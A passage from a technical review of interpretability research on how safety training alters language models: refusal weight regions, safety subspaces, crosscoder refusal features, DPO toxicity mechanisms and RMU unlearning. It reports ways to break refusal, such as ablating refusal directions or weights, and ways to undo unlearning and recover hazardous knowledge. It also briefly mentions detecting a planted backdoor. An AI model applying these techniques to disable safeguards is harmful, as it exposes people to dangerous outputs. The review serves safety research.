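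Which weights make up the 3% depends partly on the harmful requests used to find them. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with ten sets of harmful requests. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights that all ten searches selected by the number that at least one selected. With Wei and colleagues' loss-based score, the overlap in Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0.29 to 0.42, depending on how many weights each search could select. It fell to between 0.17 and 0.24 when they removed the weights also needed for ordinary instructions.

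These values are far above chance, since ten random selections of a few percent would have almost nothing in common, but they are low for something that is supposed to be the model's safety region. The choice of requests clearly affected the overlap. With another method, which scores whole neurons, adding a tenth dataset from the same source as most of the others reduced the overlap by 3.3%, while adding one from a different source reduced it by 23.7%.

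Li and colleagues compared the regions but didn't check whether each one could control refusal on all ten datasets. If they all could, the model would have several sets of weights that could each control refusal, much as Yu and colleagues found many different circuits that produced refusals. Wei and colleagues' result should therefore be read as evidence that some 3% of the weights is enough to break refusal, not that safety is stored in 3% of the weights. This fits their finding that freezing the important weights mostly failed to protect safety.

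### Low rank by nature or by design

Jain and colleagues' and Wei and colleagues' results have encouraged developers to restrict safety training to small updates. The usual method is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the old matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W(after) = W + BA

If B has r columns and A has r rows, the change to the weights has rank at most r. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) cites both studies in arguing that a low-rank change may be enough to make a reasoning model safe without disturbing its other weights. Yu and colleagues combined LoRA with the mask from their circuit search, so that only the matrix rows in the base model's refusal circuit could change. The other rows and all the attention weights stayed fixed.

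Experiments of this kind can show that a small update is sufficient, but not that ordinary safety training, which can change every weight, also produces a small update. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that the number of non-negligible singular values in its safety updates equalled the LoRA rank. The method nearly guarantees this result, which means that training used all the available rank and doesn't show how much safety requires.

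"Low rank" can also describe how sensitive the finished model is to changes in its weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities react to small weight changes in each direction. For aligned behaviour, this sensitivity fell off sharply after the first few directions. A model could have this property even if its safety update had moved the weights in thousands of directions, because most of those changes might hardly affect refusal.

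### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models and found no distinct set of directions that safety training changes. If such a set existed, developers might be able to protect it and let users train the model freely in all other directions.

They decomposed the difference between each aligned model and its base model and ranked the output directions by size. They then trained the aligned model further, on mathematics problems in one case and on harmful answers in another, and kept only the part of the new update that lay in the top k directions:

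kept update = P × new update, with P = p₁p₁ᵀ + … + pₖpₖᵀ

As a control, Ponkshe and colleagues did the same with k directions drawn at random from the same decomposition. The top directions contained no larger a share of the harmful update than the random ones, but the part they contained had more effect on both mathematics and harm. They concluded that the top directions of an alignment update are powerful in general and have no special connection with safety.

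The table shows how much of the full effect of the further training remained with half of the directions kept. On this scale, 0% is the aligned model and 100% is the model after unrestricted training.

| Model | Harm, top directions | Harm, random directions | Mathematics, top directions | Mathematics, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 52% | 21% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 56% | 45% | 52% | 43% |
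| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 69% | 43% | 57% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 49% | 22% | 36% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 44% | 28% | 29% | 0% |

As Ponkshe and colleagues say, the top directions did better than random ones in every comparison. But in four of the five models, their advantage was larger for harm than for mathematics, and in Llama-2 7B it was about three times as large. This pattern is only suggestive, because the mathematics scores are rounded to two decimal places, which can shift the percentage advantages by ten points or more. It is compatible with a partial connection between the leading directions and safety, but not with a clean separation.

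Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how far the main directions of different updates overlapped. The harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should overlap more with the alignment update, because both would act on that subspace, in opposite ways. The overlap with mathematics may be partly due to both updates coming from short training runs that started from the same aligned model.

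A lack of overlap also doesn't prove that refusal has no subspace of its own. In the toy example, refusal depends entirely on the third output coordinate. Harmful training could remove refusal by reversing ΔW, and its update would then overlap completely with the safety update. It could also remove refusal without any overlap, by teaching a later layer to ignore that coordinate.

Jain and colleagues' findings largely hold despite this criticism, because their evidence for selectivity concerns the update's inputs. They found that ΔW responded to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the update's output directions and asked whether later training uses them. An update can respond mainly to unsafe inputs and still write into directions that many other tasks use.

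*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* finds that its safety updates are nearly at right angles to the main directions of the original weights. This agrees with Jain and colleagues but doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because an update for mathematics might also be at right angles to those directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that harmful and harmless prompts occupied overlapping subspaces. Sometimes two sets of harmful prompts overlapped less with each other than with the harmless ones. This does not rule out a refusal direction, because a difference-in-means direction only requires the two groups to have different averages, and they can have different averages even if they vary along the same directions. The measurements also came from the last token the model generated, well after the point where a chat model's refusal is usually determined.

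Several later defences still assume that safety has its own directions. *LSSF* (2026) builds a low-rank "safety subspace" with a method derived from that of Wei and colleagues. *CSULoRA* (2026) takes the directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the difference between the aligned and base weights. When a user trains the model further, CSULoRA keeps the part of the new update within those directions on both the input and output sides, and weakens the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues' results point to a risk in this design, because in all five of their models the leading output directions let more of the harmful training through than random ones did.

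## Comparing features in base and chat models with sparse dictionaries

A refusal direction can mix the topic of a request with its harmfulness and the model's upcoming refusal, and a weight update writes to unlabelled directions. *Sparse dictionaries* split each activation into a few *features*, directions that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers can then look for features that a chat model has but its base model lacks.

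*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies 134 features in Gemma 2 2B that belong almost entirely to the chat model, including several for refusal. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026), which also studies Gemma 2 2B, argues that chat training mostly makes existing features active in new contexts, and that refusal is an example. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be right, because a feature can look exclusive to the chat model even if the base model uses the same direction for something else.

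### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version Galichin and colleagues used, an encoder first computes a strength for every feature and keeps only the k largest. A decoder then adds up the directions of those features:

z = TopK(W(enc) (x − b(dec)) + b(enc))

x̂ = W(dec) z + b(dec)

The vector z contains the strengths, and each column of W(dec) is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The dictionaries had 65,536 features, but at most 100 could fire (have a strength above zero) on any one token. This limit pushes each feature to specialise in something that recurs in text, such as Python programming.

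A sparse dictionary might represent the activation for a question about bombs as 8 times a "weapons" feature plus 5 times a "request for instructions" feature, plus smaller terms. The part the dictionary can't express remains as error, which can contain information the model uses.

### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Both models process the same text. Each feature j has a single strength f for each token, computed from both activations, but a separate direction d in each model:

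f = ReLU(e(base)·h(base) + e(chat)·h(chat) + b)

ĥ(base) = Σ f d(base) + b(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σ f d(chat) + b(chat)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sums run over all features. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. The *relative norm score* measures this by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

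Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

A score of 0.5 means a feature's base and chat directions are equally long, and a score of 1 means the base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a feature *chat-only* if it scores at least 0.9, *shared* if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and *base-only* if it scores at most 0.1. When the chat direction is longer, the score simplifies to 1 − ‖d(base)‖ / (2‖d(chat)‖), so a chat-only feature can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

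### How training can invent chat-only features

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of the two Gemma models, using web text and chat conversations. The original training method keeps the code sparse with an *L1 penalty*, which charges each feature for its strength times the combined length of its directions:

penalty = Σ f (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

This penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways. The first is *complete shrinkage*, which happens when the concept is present in the base model but weaker than in the chat model. Setting the base direction to zero then reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error, so the concept is left out of the base reconstruction and ends up in the error.

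In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and one or more features that represent it in the base model. Suppose a concept has strength 2 and a direction of length 1 in both models. One shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with strength 2, together add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, so training doesn't favor the shared feature.

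To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues used *latent scaling*. They took a feature's chat direction and found the multiple of it that best fitted each model's activations:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f d(chat) − h(base)‖²

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

The sum runs over tokens, and β(chat) is the same quantity for the chat activations. If the chat model expresses the concept every time the feature fires, and the base model expresses it just as strongly but only 60% of those times, ν is 0.6. Repeating the fit on the crosscoder's error reveals complete shrinkage, and repeating it on its reconstruction reveals latent decoupling.

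The remedy is a different sparsity rule, *BatchTopK*, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of text and does not penalise length. In the example above, the shared feature takes up one of those places and the split pair two, so training favours the shared feature. The table shows how many features each method labelled chat-only, and how many of those labels were false because ν was above 0.6.

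| Base and chat pair | L1: chat-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |

Chat-specificity is a matter of degree, and the number of chat-specific features depends heavily on the cut-off, so the count of 134 does not cover everything that changed in Gemma. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest norm scores, 301 had error and reconstruction ratios both below 0.2, and 979 had both below 0.4.

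BatchTopK is also biased towards shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model, because its total reduction is 1.2. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active features, they found more chat-only features, but more of these were affected by latent decoupling.

### Features that respond to different reasons for refusing

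Five of the chat-only features in Gemma relate to refusal. The lengths in the table follow from the features' norm scores, and the last column is the latent-scaling ratio for the crosscoder's reconstruction.

| What the feature responds to | Length of base direction relative to chat | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 13% | 0.22 |
| Sensitive content in general | 17% | 0.15 |
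| Harmful content in the user's message | 15% | 0.18 |
| Unethical content about race, gender and stereotypes | 16% | 0.25 |
| A refusal that the model has just given | 20% | 0.06 |

When asked how to build a bomb, the chat model activates the first feature strongly and the stereotype feature not at all. A hostile remark about French people has the opposite effect. The last feature fires after a refusal to insult Swiss people, but also after a made-up exchange in which the model declines to say where Paris is. So it seems to track refusal, whether or not the request was harmful.

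None of the five features is completely absent from the base model. Even the feature with the highest norm score in the dictionary has a base direction about 9% as long as its chat direction. That short base direction might be a faint version of the same signal, as the weak overlap between base and chat refusal directions in Olmo 3 would suggest. It could also be an artefact, since features overlap in the activation space and a chat feature can pick up a small amount of unrelated signal.

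Minder and colleagues tested two of the features by adding them to the chat model's activations while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" The harmful-instructions feature produced a statement that the model could not give instructions because cheese-making is complex and requires safety precautions. The stereotype feature, at five times its maximum observed strength, produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, the model then explained how to make cheese. This is only one illustrative prompt, but the results suggest that the features affect the stated reason for refusing.

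Using ordinary sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a related structure in which many kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features are specific to a style or subject. Adding a single refusal direction hides this structure.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the features explain

To measure what the features contribute, Minder and colleagues ran text through both models up to the middle layer. They then added the chat directions of a chosen set of features S to the base activation and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

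h(S) = h(base) + Σ f d(chat), summed over the features in S

They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the intact chat model using *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The full gap is the divergence measured with the unmodified base activation. Replacing the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation closed 59% of this gap over whole replies and 78% over the second to tenth tokens, where the gap is largest.

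The crosscoder misses a good deal of the chat activation. Over whole replies, the part it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the base and chat models than the part it reconstructed. Near the start of the reply, the reconstructed part closed more than twice as much of the gap as the unreconstructed part.

Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest norm scores and split them in half by score. Near the start of the reply, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. This supports using the norm score to identify which features matter, but each half has 1,588 features, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the 134 chat-only features. The formula, as written, also adds a feature's full chat direction without subtracting what the base activation already contains. That would make partly shared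 features overshoot, which could partly explain the other half's weak result.

None of these percentages measures refusal. The test used 512 ordinary chat exchanges, and the 134 features include some for other things chat training teaches a model to do, such as summarise, keep to a requested length and answer questions about itself.

About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the chat template's markers. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else, they closed as much of the gap between the models as the more chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly more. Much of the difference therefore arises at a few fixed positions around the user's message.

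### Why a chat-only feature need not be new

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that now fires in different contexts, because each feature has only one activation strength per token, which both models share.

Suppose the base model has a direction for "this person should not be helped", which is active on stories about villains. After chat training, the same direction is also active when a user asks for bomb instructions. Both models use the direction on the villain stories, so the crosscoder can learn a shared feature. Only the chat model uses it on the bomb request, so the crosscoder needs a second feature with the same chat direction and a base direction of zero. The second feature is chat-only by every test above. It also passes latent scaling, because the base model doesn't express the direction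 on the tokens where the feature fires.

This simple kind of reuse should produce pairs of features that point the same way but fire on different text. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. These pairs look like concepts that both models represent identically but use in different contexts. However, they involve at most about 3% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features.

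None of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any shared or base-only feature. If chat training had only activated existing features in new contexts, some of the 134 should have had a close match. This is evidence against the simplest form of reuse, but a chat-only direction could still be a slightly rotated version of an existing one or a combination of several.

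### Applying a base model's dictionary to the chat model

Galichin and colleagues tested whether chat models reuse base-model features, using ordinary sparse autoencoders trained only on base-model activations from web text. If chat training had created many new directions, these dictionaries should reconstruct chat activations poorly. The researchers measured the share of variance that each dictionary left unexplained at three depths in six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

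Within the base model, switching from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, for a total of 7% to 8%. The base dictionaries did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models. This comparison probably favours the base dictionaries, because they had two billion training tokens and the chat dictionaries had only half a billion.

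More of the loss came from the change of text than from the change of model. Qwen 2.5 had hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence about refusal in particular. Refusal may account for a tiny part of the variance in activations, so a dictionary could fail to capture it and still reconstruct the activations well. A dictionary with tens of thousands of features can also approximate a new direction by adding up several old ones.

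Earlier work had explained the transfer by saying that base and chat activations are similar. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens of web text where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of the total, depending on depth. They compared the base dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models:

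explained ratio = ‖x(chat) − x̂(chat)‖² / ‖x(chat) − x(base)‖², averaged over tokens

The ratio lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. But a ratio below 1 is easy to reach on these tokens. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 20% of their squared length, so any dictionary whose squared error is less than 20% of the squared length would score below 1.

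Galichin and colleagues also divided the number of features that fired in both models by the number that fired in either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 features active in each model, between about 18 and 67 were shared. They call the change in active features *feature drift*, a systematic shift in when existing features fire. But they had selected tokens where the two models' activations differed, which makes different features likely. Adding random noise as large as that difference to the base model's activations would be a useful baseline, since it would also change which features fire.

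### Rebuilding the refusal direction from old features

In the most relevant experiment, Galichin and colleagues computed the difference-in-means refusal direction of the Gemma 2 2B chat model. They then used the base dictionary to find the features that fired more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately for the chat model and the base model. For each model, they took the top k features and found the weighted sum, with no negative weights, closest to the chat model's refusal direction.

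| Number of features | Cosine similarity, features selected in chat model | Cosine similarity, features selected in base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only five features appeared in both lists of 64. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a weighted sum of 64 unrelated directions would typically reach a cosine similarity of about 0.17, even with negative weights allowed. Both sets clearly do better, but a cosine similarity of 0.51 still leaves 74% of the squared length unexplained (1 − 0.51²).

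A separate model classified the chat model's replies to 100 harmful requests as safe or unsafe. Ablating the partial reconstruction of the refusal direction from the 64 chat-selected features lowered the share of safe replies from 100% to about 10%, as low as ablating the full direction. Ablating the reconstruction from the base-selected features left about 70% of replies safe. Damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop, because nonsensical replies would not count as harmful help.

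Adding the chat-selected reconstruction to harmless requests caused refusals only about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the base-selected one.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that refusal largely comes from existing features that chat training repurposed. The ablation result supports this insofar as the direction they removed was a sum of base-model features, and removing it stopped most refusals. It doesn't show that each of the 64 features matters. In its work comparing models before and after fine-tuning, OpenAI warns that the features whose activations change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour in question.

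The comparison between the two lists is less convincing. Galichin and colleagues prompted the chat model with its template and the base model with the plain instruction followed by a newline. Many chat-specific features fire on template markers, so the format may explain part of the difference between the lists. The ablation test also compares a closer reconstruction with a poorer one. The best 16 chat-selected features reach a cosine similarity of 0.37, about the same as the 64 base-selected ones, so comparing the effects of those two sets would be fairer.

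The small overlap between the lists also doesn't show that the other 59 chat-selected features were inactive in the base model, which is what the drift hypothesis predicts. A feature could respond to harm in the base model but rank 65th and miss the list. Galichin and colleagues also don't describe what the 59 features respond to in the base model. If those features fired on apologies or legal warnings, for example, the case for reuse would be much stronger.

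### What the missing part could be

The 74% that the chat-selected features do not reconstruct might be new, but there are at least three other explanations. One is that much of it may be unrelated to refusal, since the direction also reflects differences in topic and wording between the harmful and harmless prompts. The ablation result favours this explanation, because ablating the reconstructed direction removes only about a quarter of the signal along the full refusal direction, yet stops most refusals.

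The method may also leave out existing features that matter. The cosine similarity was still rising between 32 and 64 features. The method also excluded features that refusal suppresses, such as one for starting a helpful answer, because it used only features that fire more on harmful requests and allowed no negative weights.

Or the dictionary may lack the right features because of the text it was trained on. The forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares autoencoders trained for the same small Qwen chat model on different datasets and concludes that one general dictionary is unlikely to suit every task. According to Galichin and colleagues, related work found that base-model dictionaries trained on chat-focused data can approximate refusal directions. They trained their own base-model dictionaries on web text, which presumably contains few requests to an assistant.

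Rebuilding the refusal direction with a dictionary trained on the chat model would help to separate these explanations from the possibility that chat training created something new. If 64 features from that dictionary also reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the refusal direction, the part they missed would be due more to the selection method than to anything chat training had created. Galichin and colleagues trained chat dictionaries for their transfer test but do not report using them to rebuild the refusal direction.

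### Testing a feature in the other model

Researchers can also add a feature from the trained model to the original one and see whether it has the same effect. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) applies this test to models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as bad medical advice. Its crosscoder has an extra training term that makes the features outside a reserved shared set predict the difference between the two models' activations. In the models trained on bad advice, one of these features controlled refusal. Adding this feature made both the original and the fine-tuned model refuse even harmless requests.

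The original models in these experiments were mostly chat models that already had safety training. The result therefore shows that narrow fine-tuning can act on an existing refusal mechanism, but it does not show what pretraining provides. The experiments also have the same weakness as adding a chat model's refusal direction to a base model, because later layers may respond to a direction that the original model never produces by itself.

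Ordinary crosscoders can miss real changes. With this method, Kassem and colleagues found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten of their fine-tuned models, while standard BatchTopK crosscoders revealed such features in only about half. Minder and colleagues found no features exclusive to the fine-tuned model when they applied BatchTopK to a medical and a reasoning fine-tune, but this may reflect BatchTopK's bias toward shared features as much as a lack of new ones.

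*Difference autoencoders*, which train only on the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation, avoid that preference. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found that they isolated a behaviour planted in a 360-million-parameter model, while an L1 crosscoder almost entirely missed it. But subtraction removes the information needed to tell whether fine-tuning reused an existing direction, because the difference looks the same whether or not the base model uses that direction elsewhere.

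Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a stricter test in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, which compared two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and translated each supposedly exclusive feature through it. They then used a language model to judge whether adding the feature changed both models' behaviour in the same way. Many of the features that a standard crosscoder ranked as most exclusive had nearly identical effects in the other model. This test could show whether Gemma's base model responds to the five refusal features as the chat model does, but not whether it ever uses them unprompted.

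*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tries to rebuild a reasoning model from the base model by adding directions that trigger particular reasoning steps and using a classifier to decide when to apply each one. This separates a behaviour from the rule for when to use it, which a crosscoder cannot do. An equivalent experiment for refusal would add a refusal direction to a base model whenever a classifier reading the model's activations detects harm. The closer the resulting refusals came to the chat model's, the less chat training would need to have added beyond a link between detecting harm and refusing.

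## What supervised, preference, unlearning and adversarial training each change inside

Safety training methods reward different things. Supervised tuning and DPO reward certain answers, some forms of unlearning reward scrambled activations, and adversarial training rewards continuing to refuse when the model's internal state is disturbed.

### Objectives that depend only on the output

Supervised safety tuning minimises −log p(y⁺ | x), where x is a harmful request and y⁺ is a written refusal. The harmful answer does not appear in this loss. DPO adds a harmful answer, y⁻, and a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model:

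loss = −log σ(β [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x))])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the difference in the square brackets. Suppose the reference model gives a refusal a probability of 0.1 and a harmful answer 0.4. If training moves both to 0.2, the difference is log 2 − log 0.5, or log 4. If training leaves the refusal at 0.1 and lowers the harmful answer to 0.1, the difference is again log 4. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by making the harmful answer less likely, without making the refusal more likely.

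In Jain and colleagues' synthetic model, DPO and an output-based form of unlearning separated safe from unsafe inputs more than supervised tuning did. But a loss on the output does not specify how the model should change inside, so training could remove whatever produces the unwanted text or leave it in place but unused.

### Toxic neurons that stay in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines what changes inside GPT-2 medium when DPO makes it less toxic. GPT-2 medium is an older base model with 24 layers and 4,096 MLP neurons per layer. Reducing toxicity is a different task from refusal, because the model learned to continue a text politely, not to decline a request.

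Their analysis treats an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ σ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

Here σ is the neuron's activation function. The key vector kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i activates on the residual stream x, and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the stream. To find neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments. The probe reached 94% accuracy, and they picked the 128 value vectors closest to its direction. The closest of these promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

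The DPO training used pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, one written by GPT-2 as usual and one steered towards toxicity. Training reduced the toxicity score to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

The weights hardly changed, and every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. This included the toxic value vectors, which could still promote the same words. Their neurons activated less because the residual stream reaching them had shifted. For example, a neuron with a key of (1, 0) receives an input of 0.5 from a residual stream of (0.5, 3). Shifting the stream by (−0.6, 0) lowers that input to −0.1 and almost switches the neuron off, although the stream as a whole has barely changed.

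This shift came from many tiny changes in earlier MLP layers. Most of the value vectors in those layers had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but this could still produce it because an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation rather than zero. If the activation is −0.1, a change of −1 in the value vector adds 0.1 to the residual stream. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, so their contributions can add up to a shift that no single neuron could produce.

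Lee and colleagues then enlarged the key vectors of seven toxic neurons, which made them activate more strongly, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic text rather than removing it. The experiment shows that the toxic vectors still worked, but it is weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by making these neurons activate less, because boosting neurons that promote swear words would probably make most models more toxic. They also used the same probe to steer the toxic half of the training pairs and to select the neurons, so the data may have favoured the neurons they later examined.

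### Small shifts in all the neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. In four models that had not yet undergone DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked by quietening these neurons, this should have produced most of the same reduction in toxicity.

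| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, and about 3% or less in Llama and Gemma. The rest came from small changes in activation across all the MLP neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by the overlap between its value vector and the toxicity direction. The contribution therefore falls if the neuron's value vector points towards toxicity and its activation decreases, or if the vector points away from toxicity and its activation increases. In each case the activation can start out positive or negative, which gives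 the four groups in the last column.

The four groups together reproduced most or all of DPO's effect. But this selection should lower toxicity almost by construction, because it includes every neuron whose contribution fell (52% to 58% of all neurons) and none whose contribution rose.

A second experiment is more informative because it used no activations from the DPO-trained models. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, using each neuron's alignment with the toxicity probe to choose the direction of the change. Toxicity fell at least as far as with DPO in all four models, with some loss on a measure of text quality, so small changes across many neurons are enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

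The percentages for the toxic neurons can't be added up as shares of a total. In Mistral, changing the 256 toxic neurons lowered toxicity to 0.455, while changing a group of about 71,000 neurons that write towards toxicity lowered it only to 0.502. The training data may also have blurred the results. Yang and colleagues reused the pairs GPT-2 had written, and Llama's perplexity rose from about 7 to 15 during DPO, so some of the widespread shift may reflect this general disturbance.

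Both studies nevertheless found that the original value vectors barely changed. Both suggest that the weight changes are small and spread out because training keeps the model close to the reference model. Lee and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on synthetic tasks, where ordinary fine-tuning without this constraint mostly changed late layers. Short training could also explain the small changes, since their DPO run converged after about 6,000 pairs.

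### Unlearning by scrambling activations

A model that refuses to explain something still contains the knowledge. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge so that a jailbreak cannot elicit it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced an unlearning method called *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), along with a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

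RMU trains on the activations at one layer, with a for the original model's activation and a′ for the new one:

forget loss = ‖a′ − c u‖², on hazardous text

retain loss = ‖a′ − a‖², on ordinary text

Before training, the developer picks a random direction u and multiplies it by a large number c. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. When the trained model is given a hazardous question, its later layers receive a large, meaningless vector, and the model outputs gibberish.

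The random direction has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a variant of the method in which a fixed direction cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Drawing a new direction at every step failed, which the paper attributes to the updates canceling each other out.

Training can remove most of the forget loss without erasing any of the original activation, although the loss is lowest when none of that activation remains. Suppose the original activation is (2, 1, 0) and the target is (0, 0, 20). The squared-error loss starts at 4 + 1 + 400 = 405. If training adds 20 to the third coordinate, the activation becomes (2, 1, 20) and the loss falls to 5, a reduction of about 99%. The first two coordinates are intact, and subtracting the 20 restores the original activation exactly. *Improving LLM Unlearning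 Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant whose target is the original activation plus a random vector, so a model that matched the target perfectly would keep the original information.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found much the same pattern in Zephyr-7B, a chat model. The length of the activations increased sharply at the layer RMU had targeted. They estimated the added "junk" direction for each subject and ablated it, which made the model coherent again and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in computer security.

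The remaining loss suggests a deeper change. Arditi and Chughtai point out that this version of RMU altered only what MLP neurons write, not what activates them. Neurons that used to supply biological knowledge may now write junk instead. If so, ablating the junk would not restore what they used to supply. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives another reason why RMU is easy to reverse. It argues that RMU changes activations largely along the directions in which they already vary most, and that further training readily undoes these changes. The paper's alternative method applies the forget loss only to directions in which activations vary less.

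A model trained with RMU also has to detect a hazardous topic before it can scramble its activations, and it may rely on pretraining for this. In a personal research note on Gemma 2 2B, duahaulaplanh reports that the model builds the junk vector from its own pretrained features for the topic. If that holds up, RMU would connect existing topic features to a new output, much as safety training seems to do for refusal.

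### Whether the knowledge is erased or hidden

*The WMDP Benchmark* tested an early version of its method with linear probes, which recovered the answers only slightly more often than chance. The paper took this as a sign that the method did more than hide the knowledge. Later work shows why such a test can mislead.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*) compared three methods on Zephyr-7B: RMU, DPO training to refuse hazardous questions, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which keeps only the part of DPO that makes the unwanted answer less likely. On multiple-choice questions, they always counted the most probable of the four options as the model's answer, so a refusal in words could not mask the model's knowledge.

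| Accuracy | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Hazardous biology, logit lens at the best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Hazardous biology, directions ablated | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

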